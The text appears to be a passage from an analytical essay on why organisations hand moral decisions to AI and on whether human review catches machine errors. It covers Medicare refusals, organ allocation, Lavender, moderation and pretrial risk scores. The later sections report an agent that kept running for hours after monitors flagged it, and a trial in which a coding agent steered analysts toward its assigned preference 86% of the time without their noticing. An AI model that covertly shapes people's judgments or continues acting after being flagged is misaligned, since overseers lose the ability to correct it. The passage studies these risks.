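Such resistance can fail when someone higher up wants control. FedScoop reports that a US agency for children and families uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. An official at the Office of Management and Budget also suggested using AI to check whether policy documents are consistent with "presidential intent". A leader who distrusts officials has a motive to replace their judgment with a program, and Conitzer's list doesn't clearly include this motive. Like the argument from transparency, it is a reason to take discretion away from officials, but a secret rule can give a leader control as well as a public one can.

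### What the public accepts

Public dislike of machines making moral decisions makes deployment less likely. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war. They traced it partly to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

People also expect machines to be much better than humans. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes a representative German survey about predicting loan defaults and reoffending. Respondents thought human experts were wrong 20% to 30% of the time but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10% of the time. According to the review, their estimate for experts is too low. If experts are wrong 35% of the time, these respondents would reject a machine with a 15% error rate, even though it would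 more than halve mistakes.

A fast machine may seem less suited to moral decisions than a slow one. In *Reverence over Rapidness*, Yang reports 12 preregistered experiments with 6,971 participants, who appreciated an AI more when it took longer over moral trade-offs than over non-moral ones with the same structure. This held for classic dilemmas and for ordinary choices about dividing resources, and even when being slow was counterproductive. The effect disappeared if the slower decision wasn't moral or didn't involve a trade-off. Yang attributes the effect to people's general intuition about how good moral decision-makers behave.

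This attitude may change how systems look more than it limits their number. An insurer could make its software wait ten seconds before showing a refusal. Customers might prefer the delay, but the insurer would keep its savings and no doctor would have read the file.

Acceptance also depends on what the AI is used for. *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 197 people about ten possible uses. Participants accepted personal health tools, such as a nutrition planner, more readily than AI in professional roles, such as deciding who is eligible for government programmes. Worry about job losses may partly explain this, since each professional use replaced a human worker. Participants appealed to rules, such as that a task needs a human, more often when they rejected a use than when they accepted one. Better accuracy might not change the minds of people who reason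 this way.

People are more welcoming when a machine only enforces a rule that humans have already made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which consumers rated AI above humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. Bonnefon and colleagues also cite growing evidence that groups at risk of biased human decisions may be the least averse to machines. So the public seems most willing to accept machines for transparency and the removal of a personal stake, which are the reasons officials have most cause to resist.

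### Has dislike slowed anything?

The clearest setback for driverless cars came when California suspended Cruise's permits after a collision, not because of how its cars might resolve a moral dilemma. That doesn't fit the explanation from Nyilasy and colleagues, who attribute slow adoption to people's unease about the moral decisions the cars would make.

The cancelled systems are better evidence. Redden and colleagues counted the factors behind each decision to stop, and one system could have several. The most common were:

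| Factor | Systems affected, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action, including city bans | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |

Public opposition had some effect. Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that apparently came before any use, many of them on facial recognition, and years of campaigning preceded the city bans. But campaigners objected to bias and inaccuracy, which is different from objecting to any machine that makes moral decisions. Thirty-one systems were already in use when governments stopped them. The researchers found their cases partly through press reports, which probably makes the press look more influential than it was. Nobody knows how many similar systems kept running.

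Brookings says low public trust slows federal adoption of AI, as do a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, and problems with procurement and funding. It doesn't say how much each one matters. The number of reported uses still rose sharply.

People's dislike of a system can only affect its deployer if they know about the system and can do something about it. Redden and colleagues found that governments usually don't tell the public where they use such systems, and that journalists often revealed their use. In the insurance example, the insurer's customers are employers, so a patient who objects to an automated refusal may have to change jobs to change insurer. Medicare patients can complain to Congress, but WISeR was not cancelled in its first year.

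### The motives in order

The motives below are ranked by how likely each is to lead an organisation to let a machine make or shape moral decisions in the next few years. They include Conitzer's seven reasons and avoiding blame.

| Place | Motive | Why it ranks here | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cost | Rivals and tight budgets both push towards it, in almost any field | Fairly strong, from official records, cancelled systems and the Medicare contracts |
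| 2 | Scale | Large platforms can't screen every post by hand | Strong for platforms, weaker elsewhere |
| 3 | Speed | Sometimes no person could act in time, but few decisions are that urgent | Strong for cars and missile defence, moderate for planned strikes |
| 4 | Better world models | Hospitals and agencies make many decisions that depend on predictions | Moderate, mainly from the UK's livers |
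| 5 | Complex optimisation | It needs a large pool of people to match, which few fields have | Strong for kidneys, thin elsewhere |
| 6 | Avoiding blame | It can add to any other motive, but few organisations would admit it | Weak, almost all from experiments on individuals |
| 7 | Transparency of process | Many courts use risk scores, but judges keep the decision | Moderate, from pretrial courts |
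| 8 | Poor human judgment, including personal stake | The people whose judgment is in doubt often have to agree | Weak, mainly from Albania |

The first three reasons could easily be in a different order, because the records group them together as efficiency. The order of the fourth and fifth is also uncertain. The table leaves out decisions that nobody assigned to an AI, since these don't require a motive, but they will become more common as more people use chatbots and agents.

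Avoiding blame is the hardest motive to rank, because it might explain many of the purchases that agencies attribute to cost, or hardly any. Internal emails from before a purchase would be much better evidence than a public register, but outsiders mostly see such emails when a court or an inquiry forces an organisation to hand them over.

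## Which reasons bring the most risk

A motive can lead to many automated decisions without being especially dangerous. People probably hand more decisions to machines to save money than to fight wars, but wrongly refusing someone a back injection does less harm than bombing the wrong house. In the table below, the column on gains covers only gains from errors, since most deployers gain something when a system works. The row on avoiding blame describes experiments because most of the evidence comes from them.

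| Motive | Decision | Could a person review it? | Did review work? | Who gained from errors | Who bore them | Can the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (driverless cars) | Braking, and moving off after a crash | Only the moving off | Cruise's car didn't wait for it | Nobody | Pedestrians | No |
| Speed against an opponent | What or whom to attack | Yes for planned strikes, barely for missiles | No for the Tornado, doubtful for Lavender | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Aircrew and civilians | No |
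| Scale | Removing posts and banning accounts | Yes, mostly afterwards | Partly, through appeals | Nobody directly | Users | Mostly |
| Cost | Refusing Medicare treatments | Yes, and the rules require it | Unknown | Vendors and taxpayers | Patients | Partly, by treating them later |
| Complex optimisation and better prediction | Who gets a kidney or liver | Yes for the plan or the rule | Slowly for livers | Patients ranked too high | Patients ranked too low | No, if they die waiting |
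| Transparency | Whom to jail before trial | Yes | Mostly not, in one city | Nobody directly | Defendants and victims of crime | Not the days in jail |
| Personal stake | Who wins a public contract | Yes | Untested | Potentially a favoured bidder | Other bidders and taxpayers | Mostly, before work starts |
| Avoiding blame | Reporting die rolls, dividing money | Not part of the experiments | Untested | The people who delegated | Recipients and researchers | Yes, the sums were small |
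| None (chatbots) | Answering someone in danger, or alerting the police | Only the alert | Staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and told nobody | Nobody | Users and other people | No, after a death |

In all eight real cases, a person could review at least part of what the machine did, but there is no good evidence for any of them that checking individual decisions caught most of the errors.

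### Harm before correction

A rough way to compare faults in different systems is to multiply four quantities:

harm before correction = decisions per day × error rate × harm per error × days until the error is stopped

The figures below are illustrative. One unit of harm is the harm of wrongly removing one post.

| | Offering organs | Removing posts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 20 | 1,000,000 |
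| Error rate caused by the fault | 5% | 2% |
| Harm per error | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harm per day | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Days until the error is stopped | 400 | 2 |
| Total harm | 400,000 | 40,000 |

The fault on the platform does 20 times as much harm per day, but the fault in the organ system lasts 200 times as long, so it does ten times as much harm in total. The totals would be equal if losing an organ offer were only 100 times as bad as losing a post, but most people would probably say it is well over 1,000 times as bad.

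The difference in duration is realistic. For more than four years before an update, the UK liver score treated cancer as if it lengthened a patient's life, whereas Meta's bug in late 2025 lasted only briefly. A patient who misses a liver offer usually doesn't know there was one, so they don't complain as twenty thousand users would if they each lost a post in one day.

Noticing a fault doesn't stop it, either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring software flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for about another two and a half hours.

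Each reason for using AI tends to raise a different factor in the risk. Using it for scale increases the number of decisions, and using it to save money can do the same, as it did in Medicare's pilot. Using it for speed raises the error rate, because nobody can catch a mistake before it takes effect. In war, speed also increases the number of targets, and the harm per error is as high as in any of the cases.

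When people give a decision to an AI because it has a better world model, the main risk is that errors continue for longer, since a wrong prediction shows up only across many patients. Errors also last longer when the AI is used for complex optimisation and maximises the wrong thing, or when people use it to avoid blame, because they are slow to examine a choice they wanted to escape. If the AI came to make the decision without anyone assigning it, there may be no one counting its errors.

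Transparency should shorten the time it takes to find errors, because outsiders can test a public rule. But a rule that nobody may overrule will get more unusual cases wrong. Taking a decision away from officials with a personal stake should lower the error rate, unless whoever maintains the system acquires the same stake.

The formula leaves out whether anyone compensates the victims. It also treats a thousand small harms as equal to one large one, which is questionable when the large one is a death.

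### Is a decision safer because someone can review it?

We can't conclude that a decision is safe just because somebody could have reviewed it. Most of Conitzer's verdicts imply that the risk depends on whether people can review the decision, which would make emergency braking one of the most dangerous cases and a strike planned for next week one of the safer ones. The record suggests the opposite. Waymo's cars seem to injure fewer people than human drivers do, whereas the officers who described Lavender reportedly rushed reviews that could have taken much longer. Conitzer is concerned with how bad the consequences could get, so a low average injury rate doesn't refute him.

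Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight have two flaws. People generally can't perform the required oversight, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Because the policies still seem to solve the problem, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty tools and blame the overseer later. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The agency would then submit both to the public for approval.

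His second point is harder to prove than his first because it depends on whether agencies would have held back without the promise of oversight. For instance, CMS's promise that clinicians would decide on refusals may have reassured people, but it doesn't show how often those clinicians disagree with the software.

Experiments mostly support Green's first point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which a risk score sometimes widened the racial disparity in participants' pretrial decisions. Skilled reviewers can also do worse with automated advice. The Transmitter reports a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six readers are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the result is surprising because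 experts might be expected to benefit most from a second opinion.

Rewarding accuracy may do little to stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro in which 3,132 participants could answer hard questions or say they didn't know. When the researchers showed them wrong suggestions from an AI, far fewer admitted not knowing. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The suggestions were deliberately wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people would do better overall with an AI that is usually right.

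A reviewer can also work hard and still miss the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, one that causes no visible failure. Their success varied a lot between tasks, yet their confidence hardly changed. An organisation will therefore learn little about how many errors its reviewers miss by asking whether they are confident.

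### The 86% trial

Pistillo and colleagues worry that a person who formally approves an AI system's proposal may not be the one making the decision. They cite a randomised trial, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding agent. The analysts had to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme raised productivity and whether to expand it.

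Each analyst had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include, each with two reasonable options. The researchers randomly picked one option for the agent to favour in each choice and didn't tell the analysts. The agent could argue for its option but not distort the data, and it had to concede if the evidence went against that option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, ranging from 81% to 92% across the four choices. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%. They picked a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when it didn't, so reversing the agent's preference would have changed about 72 choices in every 100.

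Already having an opinion gave analysts limited protection against an AI agent's influence. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% credited the AI. About half of those who completed the final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

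The trial covered only one task, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents stronger preferences than they would normally have. The effect on the final advice was also weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. In the main analysis, this effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Working with the agent may have improved the analysis, since 3 of its 50 users made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 analysts who worked without it. However, those 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average.

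Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't making a mistake when they followed the agent, and the trial is weak evidence that reviewers accept bad proposals. But a moral decision is often a choice between defensible options, such as whether price should count for 60% or 70% when a government scores bids, or how many years of life a liver score should count. An official who asks an agent to draft such a rule might adopt the agent's preference and believe it was her own, and an auditor looking for errors wouldn't find any.

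### When review does help

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno ask whether the reviewer has the time, information, incentives and mental engagement to contest the machine's output. At least one of these was missing or doubtful in each of three cases. The Patriot crew lacked information, the officers using Lavender reportedly took too little time, and Medicare's reviewing clinicians work for companies with a stake in refusals.

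A reviewer also has to be selective, especially if the machine is already accurate. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

so review reduces errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, she must overturn fewer than about 3.2% of its correct decisions. Otherwise she does more harm than good, assuming that all errors are equally bad. This helps explain why most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made matters worse with their overrides.

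Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer should help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. But Anthropic's trial suggests that people often abandon an early opinion once the agent starts to argue. It would be safer for one person to decide without seeing the recommendation and for someone else to settle any disagreement.

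Another safeguard is to restrict what the machine may do alone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a proposed model for distributing humanitarian aid, would let the software queue households for review but never reject anyone. A similar rule works for Medicare because approving one patient doesn't use up another's treatment. With scarce aid, though, the money may run out partway down the queue, and the households below that point get nothing even though no person has decided to reject them.

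Reviewers can also have too much to read. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them after further filtering by AI. If an incident added 5,000 transcripts that needed human review, clearing them would take 100 weeks at that pace, although the company could presumably work faster in an emergency. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control" from management theory and argue that developers need to know how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. That number should be lower when mistakes are more serious.

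An organisation can measure whether a particular review works. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how many they spot. Medical laboratories have to process samples whose results the examiners already know. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws in the same way and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the staff. CMS could slip in files that independent doctors agree deserve approval and count how many the vendors' clinicians refuse. Such tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people pay more attention when they suspect a test.

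The clearest successes in the nine cases came from people who examined a whole system instead of one decision at a time, such as the team behind the liver-score calculator and the researchers in Dane County. They had time and could test many cases, and they gained nothing when the system made a mistake. Their approach is closer to what Green recommends than to having an official review each decision. It still doesn't help a defendant whose case is unusual and needs somebody to look at it.

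### When the deployer gains from mistakes

A deployer that profits from errors has a reason to let them continue, and even a good test of reviewers achieves little if the deployer prefers not to act on the result. Australia's robodebt system brought in money when it was wrong, and kept running for years despite criticism. Waymo had nothing to gain from flooded cars, and restricted its fleet the same day.

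Improving a system can also change which kinds of error remain, even if no one intends harm. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly approves 100 requests and wrongly refuses 100 every month. The insurer investigates the wrongful approvals because they cost it money, and fixes 80. It waits for complaints about the wrongful refusals, and fixes 20. It can now truthfully report half as many errors, but 80 of the remaining 100 harm patients, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show.

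However, there are good reasons to doubt that the deployer's gain determines the risk. NHS Blood and Transplant gained nothing from underrating patients with cancer, yet the fault lasted for years. Cruise didn't profit from dragging a pedestrian, but it wanted to keep its cars on the road, and nearly every deployer has some reason to keep a system running. A company that profits from errors may also lose more later through lawsuits or lost contracts. The conflict of interest may also come from a contract rather than from using a machine, as it does in Medicare's pilot.

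A contract still does more damage when a machine can apply it cheaply to many more patients. The deployer's gain also matters most when victims can't tell that something went wrong or can't afford to object, since the deployer may then be the only one able to correct the error. Conitzer's mild verdict on cost depends on periodic review going well, but a deployer that saves money on every refusal has less reason to make sure it does. WISeR's contract would reward vendors for wrongful refusals, but there is no proof yet that they have profited from many.

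The need to act faster than an opponent seems to bring the most risk overall, because its errors kill people and armies can cite the opponent to justify even a pace they chose themselves. Cost probably comes next. It would rank much lower if judged only by how easily people can review its use, but it affects so many decisions and can weaken the checks on them. Avoiding blame could be as bad as cost for the same reason, but there is too little evidence from real organisations to rank it. The risk from better world models depends mainly on whether outsiders can test the model.

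### Compared with what?

This ranking can't be precise, partly because most cases involve several motives. Meta's unchecked removals, for example, are probably due to cost as well as scale. If Lavender worked as the officers described, the army wanted both speed and a longer list of targets. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all of the harm to the motive in the first column.

Failures are also better documented than successes. A crash leads to an investigation and a wrongful ban may lead to a news story, while a kidney exchange that works for ten years gives journalists little to write about. So the table probably makes automated decisions look worse than they are on average. The table also misses some failures, since a patient who gives up after a refusal may never appear in any report.

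A machine should be compared with whoever would otherwise have decided. If it takes over existing decisions, the formula should use its error rate minus the previous one. When the machine's error rate is lower, every day of delay causes harm. If the machine adds decisions that nobody made before, as with most of WISeR, it should be compared with making no such decision.

Nowak describes an example from Togo, where the Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to rank households for aid. In rural areas it missed 53% of eligible households. This was slightly better than the options available at the time, since choosing whole regions instead would have missed 55% to 67%. A standard test based on household characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it required a registry that Togo didn't have. Togo could have built a registry over a few years, but a government that already has a tolerable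 system may feel less need to pay for one.
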